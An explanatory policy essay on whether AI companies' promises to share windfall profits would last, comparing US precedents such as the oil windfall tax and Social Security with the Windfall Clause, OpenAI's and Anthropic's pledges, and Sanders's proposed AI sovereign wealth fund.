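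Sharing a windfall is harder, because the interests do conflict. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, describe a rich elite that governs a poor majority. The poor can threaten a revolution only now and then, usually in a crisis. The elite offers to redistribute income, but everyone knows that once the threat passes, the elite will have no reason to keep paying. The elite could avoid this problem by handing over enough money at once. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* explains that the problem arises when the payments must stretch over several years and the threat may fade before they end. In this theory, elites solved the problem by giving the poor the vote, and with it the power to set taxes.

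### What it costs to break a promise

Suppose that a company promises the public 20 percent of its future profits. Call the amount due X, and call the cost of breaking the promise K. K might include lawsuits, lost customers and hostile new laws. A company that considers only its own interest will pay if K is greater than X. If K is $5 billion, the result depends on the size of the profits:

| Profits | Amount due (X) | Cost of breaking the promise (K) | What the company does |
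|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion | Pays |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | Breaks the promise |

The promise fails once profits pass $25 billion. If the smaller profit has a 90 percent chance and the larger one 10 percent, the company has promised an average of $3.8 billion but will deliver an average of only $1.8 billion. The whole shortfall comes from the windfall, which the promise was meant to share. Bargaining would recover little of it, because the company would pay no more than $5 billion to avoid the $5 billion cost of breaking its promise.

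A fixed K can't protect a promise of unlimited size, so the most useful protections make K grow with the windfall. A binding contract does this. Suppose a company that breaks its promise has an 80 percent chance of losing in court and having to pay in full. Breaking a $20 billion promise would then cost $16 billion on average, plus the original $5 billion. That is more than the cost of keeping the promise, so the company pays. The promise now holds for profits of up to $125 billion. But a contract protects the public only if the company cannot rewrite it. OpenAI rewrote its own rules when it dropped a cap on its investors' profits.

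Contracts do less to bind a government. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that the state enforces most contracts, so nobody outside the state can force it to keep its own. Rulers who gave up power in exchange for a pension could not be sure that citizens would keep paying it, either. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, this problem is why inefficient institutions often persist.

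Another way to raise K is to hand over property early. If the public already owns 20 percent of a company's shares, the company would have to take those shares away to break its promise, which is harder than declining to pay. *A Theory of Political Transitions* similarly argues that land reform and education can make a political settlement last because they are hard to reverse. This protection depends on the state respecting property rights. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) notes that for much of history only economic elites had secure property rights.

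Voters raise K for politicians, who can lose office for cutting a popular benefit. They have little direct power over a company, though they can elect people who will tax it. Reputation can also help when the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, and Acemoglu treats it as a partial substitute for enforcement. It probably helps least with a windfall, because a company that has earned more than it will ever need to borrow or raise has less need for a good reputation.

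### The case for asking early

There is a good argument for getting promises before the money arrives. Suppose that ten companies are racing to build the most profitable AI, each with a 10 percent chance of winning, and each is asked to promise the public $20 billion if it wins. The promise costs each company $2 billion on average, so each might sign in return for goodwill worth $3 billion. Once the winner is known, it would refuse to give up $20 billion for the same goodwill.

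The weakness of this argument is that signing may cost a company little only because it doesn't expect to pay. If K, the cost of breaking the promise, is only $5 billion, the winner will break it and lose at most $5 billion. For a company with a one-in-ten chance of winning, the expected cost of signing is then at most $0.5 billion, but it is this low because the promise is worth little. An early promise is valuable if the companies also agree to measures that raise K, such as transferring shares or giving an outside body the right to sue, while each still thinks it may not have to pay.

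Waiting has one political advantage, because a visible windfall makes people angry. Presidents had been proposing a tax on the oil companies' gains since 1974, but Congress did not pass one until 1980, when drivers had recently queued for gasoline.

### The peace dividend and revenue sharing

In the late 1960s many Americans expected the end of the Vietnam War to free money for social programs. Three weeks before Nixon took office, the Cabinet Coordinating Committee on Economic Planning for the End of Vietnam Hostilities estimated in its *Report to the President* (1968) that this "peace-and-growth dividend" would reach $22 billion a year by fiscal 1972. This was the money that would be left in the budget after existing programs grew and temporary wartime taxes expired.

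The committee then listed possible uses. New or larger civilian programs would take $40 billion, fully funding existing ones would take $6 billion, and keeping cash benefits in line with prices would take $4 billion. A negative income tax would need another $15 billion to $20 billion. Together, these made at least $65 billion in claims on $22 billion. The committee also suggested that Congress might pass new programs "on a standby basis" so they would be ready when the money came.

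The peace dividend never appeared as a separate sum. In February 1970 the White House predicted a budget surplus of $1.5 billion for the fiscal year then under way, but the year ended with a deficit of $2.9 billion, according to *Nixon* (1970), a magazine article from that summer. A slowing economy had cut corporate tax receipts. Military spending was 8.9 percent of GDP in 1969 and lower in each of the next 26 years, all of which ended in deficit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Percentages of Reality*. But total federal spending rose as a share of GDP, so other programs absorbed the savings. The title of Knoll's 1970 article, *Who Stole the Peace Dividend?*, implies that the money belonged to someone. But no law had given it to anyone and nobody had promised it, so spending it elsewhere carried no penalty.

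In October 1972, the month the Senate rejected his guaranteed income, Nixon signed general revenue sharing into law. Under this program, the federal government gave money to state and local governments with few conditions. It paid out more than $83 billion by 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service's *General Revenue Sharing*. About 39,000 governments received a share, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Revenue Sharing*.

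Congress had given the program a trust fund but had not made it permanent, so supporters had to win a renewal every few years. They won one in 1976. In 1980 Congress dropped the states from the program to help balance the federal budget, leaving only local governments. It renewed the program again in 1983 at $4.6 billion a year, the same amount local governments had received since 1977, though prices had risen a great deal.

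By 1986 the federal deficit had become the main issue. The Senate voted 54 to 41 to end revenue sharing, and the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shell Game* called the vote a sham. In August, Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1986) called revenue sharing "non-essential" and said that his advisers would recommend vetoing an extension. The program expired on 30 September.

The trust fund didn't protect the recipients even while the program lasted. A deficit-reduction law of 1985 withheld 4.3 percent of the local governments' money for fiscal 1986. They sued, arguing that the revenue-sharing law entitled them to it, and a federal district court agreed. An appeals court reversed the decision because Congress had clearly meant to reduce the deficit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Local Governments Lose Suit to Get Revenue-Sharing Funds*. As Acemoglu's argument would predict, the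 later law overrode the earlier one.

### The oil windfall tax

The closest American precedent for taxing an AI windfall is the tax on crude oil that Congress passed in 1980. Federal price controls had kept some American oil at about $6 a barrel while world prices approached $30. In April 1979, Jimmy Carter decided to lift the controls gradually. Tax Notes' *The Windfall Profit Tax* (2005) recounts that he asked Congress to tax the resulting gains and spend the money on public transit, new energy sources and help with fuel bills for poor families.

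Despite its name, the windfall profit tax of 1980 was charged on each barrel of oil rather than on profits. It applied to the gap between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. The rate was up to 70 percent for oil from old wells and 30 percent for newly discovered oil. This difference followed the logic of Kydland and Prescott. Companies had already drilled the old wells, so a high tax on that oil would discourage little production, while a high tax on new oil might stop companies from looking for it.

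The provision for poor families weakened as the bill moved through Congress. The Senate Finance Committee approved a version that set aside $64.8 billion for lower-income households in a trust fund, but the full Senate then deleted most of the bill's trust funds. The final law only created a Treasury account and suggested using 60 percent of it for income tax cuts, 25 percent for low-income assistance and 15 percent for energy and transportation.

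Russell Long, still chairman of the Finance Committee, used a $10 bill to show the Senate that earmarking money did not commit Congress to spending it that way (*Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1980*, Congressional Record, 26 March 1980). He folded down a corner and said that he might have had a meal in mind when he did so, but could still spend the money on a taxi. Senator Henry Bellmon of Oklahoma thought the percentages would bind Congress. Long answered that they bound nobody, and that even a trust fund would only oblige later members to explain why they were using the money for something else.

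Most of the expected money never came. Congress expected the windfall profit tax to raise $393 billion by 1990, but it raised $80 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. After subtracting lost income tax and the tax on the government's own oil, the gain was about $38 billion. Congress had expected $223 billion in net revenue. A quarter of that would have been about $56 billion, but a quarter of the actual gain was less than $10 billion.

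Most of the shortfall came from falling oil prices. At 1980's average world price of $32.37, a large company selling a barrel of old oil would have owed 70 percent of the $19.56 above the base price, or $13.69. By 1988 the average price was $13.25 and the base price had risen to $19.54, so the company would have owed nothing. Congress also added exemptions in 1981, but these cost little. Nason (1983), in *Revenue Effects of the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act*, estimated for the Congressional Budget Office that exemptions and lower rates accounted for about $1.2 billion of that year's $21 billion shortfall.

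Ronald Reagan promised in 1980 to repeal the tax, but it lasted through the first seven years of his presidency. Congress had a reason to keep it while it was raising money. In 1987 it raised only $15 million, not enough to justify the paperwork for companies and the tax authorities. The House approved the repeal by 312 to 107 as part of a trade bill, which became law in August 1988. The tax was repealed because the windfall had gone, and the oil companies had not managed to defeat it before then. A tax on AI could last as long and still raise very little for the public if profits fall short of the forecasts.

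### The child tax credit and Social Security

In March 2021, Congress raised the maximum child tax credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also made the full amount available for the first time to families with little or no income. For one year the United States had a form of guaranteed income for families with children, a policy the Senate had refused in 1972. Child poverty fell from 9.7 percent to 5.2 percent, although other pandemic payments also helped.

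Many Democrats expected families to defend the larger credit so strongly that no Congress would dare to end it. They were relying on decades of research by political scientists, who had found that new benefits create groups of voters with a reason to protect them. But Congress had written the increase for a single tax year, and the Biden administration could not find the votes to extend it. Opponents could let the increase expire without a recorded vote to take money away from anyone.

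One explanation for the wrong forecast is that it treated taxpayers as the only losers, with the cost spread thinly over all of them. Each employer had more reason than each taxpayer to object to generous pandemic benefits, because workers with another source of income could refuse bad jobs. This explanation fits the extra unemployment pay of 2020 and 2021 better than the child credit, which parents kept when they took a job. Time may matter more, since a year is probably too short for families to arrange their lives around a payment. Families who received the least under the old rules may also have had the least political influence.

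Social Security, created in 1935, shows how a promise can last even though Congress can legally break it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to the benefits. Bellmon reminded the Senate in 1980 that "if the next Congress chooses, it can wipe out social security", but added that this becomes very hard once people are used to receiving the benefits. Congress reduced the promised benefits in 1983 by raising the retirement age from 65 to 67, but it phased in the change over decades and spared people who had already retired.

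The program continues unless Congress votes to end it. Workers pay for it through a tax on their wages and tend to feel they have earned it, and older people vote in large numbers. Each new retiree raises the cost of keeping the promise and adds to the number of voters who would punish a politician for breaking it. The penalty for breaking the promise (K) therefore grows with the cost of keeping it (X), which would not happen if the penalty were fixed.

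### What separates the promises that lasted?

| Promise | Dates | What it took to end it | Who got the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace dividend | Forecast in 1968, absorbed by 1970 | Nothing, as no law created it | Nobody in particular |
| Revenue sharing | 1972–86 | Letting it expire | State and local governments |
| Oil windfall tax | 1980–88 | A vote to repeal it | The Treasury |
| Larger child tax credit | 2021 | Letting it expire | Families with children |
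| Social Security | Since 1935 | A vote to repeal it | Retired workers and their families, among others |

The simplest reading is that a promise lasts when ending it requires a vote to take money from a large group of people who already receive it. Social Security is the only one of the five that fits this description, and the only one that has survived. But five cases are too few to establish a rule, and famous programs are a biased sample because people remember the great successes and the public failures. Social Security also benefits from contributions, decades of habit and elderly recipients, so its survival can't show which advantage matters most.

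Two programs that emerged from the defeat of Nixon's plan offer some evidence about what makes a promise last. Supplemental Security Income has lasted since 1974, although its recipients are poor people who are elderly or disabled and make up a small part of the electorate. It had no expiry date, so the size of the group that benefits may matter less than whether the program continues unless Congress ends it. The Earned Income Tax Credit weakens that explanation because it was temporary at first and Congress still kept it, though an expiry date does make a program vulnerable.

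All three survivors pay people whom many voters regard as deserving: retired workers, people who cannot be expected to work, and low-paid workers. The larger child credit also paid parents who had no earnings, and they lost the most when it lapsed. This fits Steensland's view of why Nixon's plan failed and is a warning for anyone who proposes an AI dividend for everybody. The main American evidence to the contrary is Alaska's oil dividend, which has lasted for decades and goes to residents whether or not they work.

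## Would AI companies keep a promise to give away windfall profits?

No leading AI company has publicly signed a windfall clause, which would bind it in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have made other promises to share their gains. OpenAI replaced its main promise after six years, while it was still losing billions of dollars. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their stock, but they can legally change their minds.

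### How the clause would work

The idea comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that OpenAI helped to fund. *The Windfall Clause* defines a windfall as a yearly profit, before income tax, that reaches about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in that year. It uses a share of world output because a fixed sum would look less extraordinary if AI made the whole economy much larger.

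Payments would rise in brackets, as income tax does. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly its level in 2026.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
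| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2 percent of world output, would pay nothing on the first $120 billion. It would pay 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20 percent of the last $1.2 trillion, which is $240 billion. The total, $250.8 billion, is a little over 10 percent of its profit. A company with a profit of $600 billion would owe only $4.8 billion, or less than 1 percent.

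The small payments in the 1 percent bracket would give the company and the recipients some practice before the sums grew large. They would also help in court, because a company that had already paid would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound by the clause.

AI companies are a long way from these thresholds. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which is a profit of about $7.4 billion at an annual rate. That profit would have to grow 16-fold before Anthropic owed anything and about 160-fold before the 20 percent rate applied.

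Anthropic's rapid growth makes the 20 percent bracket look closer. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and it grew by 45 percent in the third quarter. With a 20 percent profit margin, a company would need revenue of $6 trillion to reach the bracket. Anthropic would get there in about three years if it kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, but its revenue would then equal 5 percent of world output.

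The definition of profit also matters. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to the company's rising share price, which forced it to revalue notes that convert into stock, and notes that its cash flow was positive. Under a clause based on reported income, Anthropic would have counted as a company in deep trouble while its owners were getting much richer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using the company's stock market value instead, which is harder to push down on paper without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no money.

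### Who would get the money, and could a board sign?

The company would sign the contract with a separate body, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor. They want it to spend the money effectively, answer for its decisions, give the public some say and keep the companies' support. The public might elect its officers, for example, or have the right to sue over how it manages the money. They assume the money should go to people all over the world, but leave open whether poorer countries should get more.

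The clause would have far fewer defenders than Social Security has. Divided equally among the world's population, $250.8 billion comes to about $30 a person. Few people would organize to protect a payment that small, and most recipients could not vote in the country where the company is based.

Whether directors may sign such a promise depends mainly on Delaware law, which governs more large American companies than any other state's. Delaware courts usually defer to directors who believe that a gift helps the company, for instance by earning goodwill, as long as the gift is reasonable. To decide what is reasonable, the courts have looked to the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10 percent of taxable income.

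O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, not by what the company ends up paying. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later exercised the options for a pre-tax gain of over $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a small company, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them.

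*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that promise costs about $650 million today, in 2010 dollars. The drug company Gilead, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

This argument gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. If the chance of a windfall is 10 percent and payments start ten years after signing, the same calculation gives an expected cost of about $170 billion, which directors would have trouble justifying by goodwill alone. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign, which is why they call the project urgent. The companies most likely to sign are therefore those with the least prospect of a windfall to share.

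Two things make a pledge easier to defend in court. Under the illustrative schedule, the total payment stays below 10 percent of profit until profit reaches about $2.3 trillion, so even in hindsight most payments would fit the guideline that Delaware courts have used. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so a shareholder who sued over a pledge would find it harder to win than in a suit against an ordinary company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

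### Why rivals might sign

AI companies might sign a windfall clause out of goodwill or because they fear heavier taxes or nationalization. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives a third reason, that a clause could make a race between AI companies less dangerous for them.

Their model extends one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each company has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster. Safety slows the company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much a company hates to see a rival win. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses this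 level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

winner's safety = its lead in capability ÷ e

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Now suppose both companies pledge half of the prize and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Winning is then worth 0.9, and losing is worth 0.65 because the loser also benefits from the winner's donation. Losing is now 72 percent as good as winning, up from 50 percent, so the leader has less reason to cut corners.

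| | No clause | Half the prize pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning, if no disaster | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Value of losing, if no disaster | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 72% |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both companies gain because the prize is more likely to survive. In the paper's main example, which has two companies, pledging the whole prize benefits both as long as they consider the donation no more than 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Joining is worthwhile in more cases when competitors are more numerous, more evenly matched or more hostile to each other. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, so that no company would hold out for others to sign first.

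These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has only one winner, who can't earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and the disaster ruins every company equally. A company that thinks its own AI is safe would see little benefit in the clause.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that early pledges are credible, because companies would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead. Their formulas support this less well than the paper suggests. A leader whose advantage is at least e chooses full safety anyway, so a clause only costs it money. In their main example, the leader's advantage is that large about 56 percent of the time.

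A larger problem is that the winner may not pay once the race is over. In the example above, a winner that has avoided disaster can either keep the whole prize, worth 1, or honor its pledge and keep 0.9. By then it already has the benefit that made signing worthwhile. Kydland and Prescott described this commitment problem, but the model has no stage at which the winner decides whether to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt a court case, but reply that companies have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit beforehand. Companies may therefore want an enforceable contract, but that doesn't show they could write one.

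### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at one hundred times the original stake for the first round. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was the closest any leading AI company has come to a windfall clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues cited it as a precedent for the clause they proposed.

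OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns on 28 October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, which The Statesman's *Explained* values at $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was worth $852 billion. At that price a 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion, although selling shares to new investors may have reduced the foundation's percentage.

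The exchange gave the Foundation more if OpenAI has ordinary success and less if it has an extreme windfall. Suppose, as a simplification, that investors had put in $10 billion under a hundredfold cap, so that they could receive up to $1 trillion:

| Total value to share out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
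| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The warrant would narrow the gap in the last row by an amount that depends on its terms. A cap is a promise about only the windfall, most of which the Foundation gave up.

OpenAI changed its promise before it had made enormous profits. It needed capital, and a cap on returns made the company harder to fund and to list on a stock exchange. A promise can fail long before there are profits to share if it deters investors, though theories of commitment usually focus on winners who refuse to pay.

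The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain for the public because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity, which allowed them to object to the restructuring. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans. Directors must consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security, and the Foundation can stop the release of a model. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the coalition called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission.

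Whether the Foundation got a fair price is in dispute. According to a July commentary in Fortune (2026), no independent appraiser checked the value of what it gave up, and California's attorney general is still investigating OpenAI. The commentary also notes that the Foundation can sell its shares and still control the board, so it could spend the money without losing its power over the company.

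### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledge

Anthropic has promised stock instead of a share of future profits. It announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested both paying in shares and linking the amount to market value.

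Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *"Voluntary, revocable"* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. At its present profits, Anthropic would owe nothing under a windfall clause. If its yearly profit ever reached $2.4 trillion, the clause would take about $251 billion a year, while a 5 percent stake would carry a claim on about $120 billion of that profit.

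It is unclear how far the fund would grow. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable and each 50 percent rise counted from the previous step, the board could add 2 percent five times, for a total of 15 percent. If each rise were instead measured against the original baseline, the total could reach 41 percent. Anthropic says it will publish more about these milestones in the coming months. Either way, the board would not be obliged to add anything.

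The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the transfer of shares does less to bind Anthropic than handing them to an outside charity would. No outside charity has a claim to them yet, and Anthropic has not said when the fund will start giving money away. Anthropic chose this form so that it could decide later how to give, including through direct payments to particular groups of people, but that flexibility makes the promise harder to enforce.

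Separately, about half of the staff take part in a donation program. The company gives three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Much of this money may go first to donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities. These funds have no yearly payout requirement, so charities could wait years for the money.

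The founders' pledge is larger and weaker. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have each promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. But the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not fixed the timing, amounts or recipients. A lockup also bars the founders from selling for up to a year after the offering, though they can sell some shares earlier.

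Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all of their wealth in the company without losing their majority of votes on general shareholder matters, which makes their pledge easier to keep. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that they control 50.1 percent of those votes through a special share. A founder keeps a say in how to use it as long as he or she retains 2 percent of the ordinary shares held at the offering. A separate trust appoints most of the board.

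There is some precedent for keeping such promises. Before its 2004 public offering, Google announced that it would give about 1 percent of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that it followed through the next year. But a company can give away 1 percent much more easily than 80 percent.

OpenAI has made less of its plans public. It submitted a confidential draft of its own filing in June 2026 and said it had "not decided on timing yet", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Until it publishes the filing, outsiders can't compare what it tells investors about the Foundation with what it told the attorneys general.

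### Could a company escape a signed clause?

A signed windfall clause would be stronger than any of these pledges because somebody could sue to enforce it, but a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would still look for a way out.

A company that had signed a windfall clause could move its profits to an affiliate that had not. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign and would count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. If the company sold its AI to an outsider, the clause would count the price as profit. These are good answers for a company that is already earning a windfall. They are weaker for a company with no profits yet, which could move its best technology into a new firm at a low price and owe nothing on the sale. A court might call this bad faith, but it would have to work out years later what the technology had been worth.

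Investors might also prefer rivals that had not signed, which is close to what happened with OpenAI's cap. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting the company sell new ones with a higher claim on the windfall. This would help the company raise money, but the company could also shrink the public's part by selling more of these senior shares. The contract would need to limit such sales, which would again make it somewhat harder to raise money.

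The company could also refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful bodies in the world, and might bribe or threaten officials or outspend its opponents in court. They propose giving the distributor an ownership stake in the company, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and letting the distributor use any AI that would give the company an advantage in the lawsuit. They concede that these measures would not remove the risk.

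These protections work only if the distributor is independent of the company. Anthropic's fund is not independent today, so Anthropic would have to sue itself to enforce the promise. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate legal body that state officials oversee, which probably explains why it came out of the restructuring with a large stake. Anthropic could make its own promise much harder to break by transferring the fund's shares to an outside charity with the right to sue for the additional 2 percent steps. That would be easiest to do now, while nobody knows how much those steps will be worth.

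## Could a public fund owning shares in AI companies pass and last?

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take shares in AI companies now instead of waiting for the companies to keep their promises. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would give the fund half of each large AI company and pay out 5 percent of the fund's value every year. The bill has almost no chance in the present Congress. If a later Congress passed it, the companies would find it hard to take the shares back, but the yearly payments would depend on a new vote in Congress and on dividends that most of the companies do not pay.

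### How the Sanders bill would work

The tax in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The act defines AI business broadly to cover AI data centers, the chips and equipment inside them, robots that use AI, and models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Chipmakers and cloud companies would therefore owe the tax along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

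A company would pay in new shares. If it had 1 billion shares, it would issue another billion and give them to the Treasury. The company would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders would own half of it instead of all.

Companies would also owe the fund one share for every share they issued later, including shares for employees, although Sanders describes this as a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, with the fund and private shareholders holding $50 billion each. It then raises $10 billion from new investors to build data centers. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion, the new investors $10 billion and the earlier private shareholders $45 billion. The share sale has cost those earlier shareholders $5 billion. Many companies would probably borrow instead, since the bill doesn't tax debt, and the added debt would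 make the fund's shares riskier.

Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, so that the fund owned only the AI part. Amazon, for example, would have to split its AI data centers from its shops. The breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T took two years after the company agreed to it in January 1982. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) also points to the large number of companies that the definition would cover.

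The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, seven commissioners to vote the shares and put representatives on company boards. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to one party. But the Senate majority leader would list the candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House those for the other three, so a party that controlled both chambers would choose all the candidates. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of other agencies who had similar protection while they challenged their removal in court.

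### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a person

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at the share prices of June 2026, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The payout follows from that:

5 percent of $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 342 million people = about $1,020 each

A family of four would get about $4,100. Nixon's $1,600 guarantee would be worth roughly $13,500 today, so the AI payment would be less than a third as large. But the family could keep all of it no matter how much it earned.

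The fund would have difficulty raising $350 billion in cash. It would start with only shares, and the bill bars any payout that would require selling them. The money would therefore have to come mainly from dividends, which companies pay to all shareholders alike. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5 percent of their combined value of $14 trillion. Large American companies pay a little over 1 percent on average. At 1.2 percent, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $245 a person.

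The fund's half of Anthropic's operating profit would cover only about a tenth of the company's share of the yearly payout. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $750 billion at its November listing price, so its share of the payout would be $37.5 billion. If Anthropic paid out all of its operating profit, about $7.4 billion a year, and invested nothing, the fund would get $3.7 billion. Companies that lose money would contribute nothing.

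The commissioners could use their votes to press for bigger dividends, but that money would come out of investment. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites projections that AI investment in the United States will reach nearly $600 billion in 2026, less than the $700 billion in dividends the payout would require.

Selling shares is the other way to raise cash. Under the bill, the commissioners cannot be forced to sell shares to fund payouts, but they may choose to. If they sold 5 percent of the fund's shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years. After the first sale, the fund could no longer block a shareholder vote on its own, since that takes half of the votes. The public is therefore unlikely to get both the control that Sanders wants and the payments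 he advertises until AI companies earn far more.

The payments would also rise and fall with the stock market. The PHLX, an index of chipmakers' shares, lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. If the whole fund had fallen that far and stayed there, the payment would have dropped from about $1,020 to about $780 within a year, because the bill averages the fund's value over only twelve months. With a five-year average, which Alaska uses, the first payment would have fallen by about 5 percent.

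The public would own half of the companies, so if AI shares fell, it would bear half of the loss. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and not the federal government, but this is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares.

### Who would pay, and could they sue?

The $7 trillion would come from existing shareholders, many of whom are saving for retirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that eight large technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If all of their business counted as AI, the tax would take about a fifth of the value of a fund that tracks the index, or $20,000 from someone with $100,000 in it. Much of their business is not AI, so the real loss would be smaller, but opponents could give millions of voters a dollar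 figure for what they would lose.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled Congress. Even then, it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Shareholders could also go to court. The Congressional Research Service says in one sentence that companies or their shareholders "may challenge its constitutionality", but does not name a clause or predict who would win.

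The most obvious argument against the tax rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Taxes are not takings, and supporters argue that this holds even when people pay in something other than money. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, relies on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax from oyster packers in shells.

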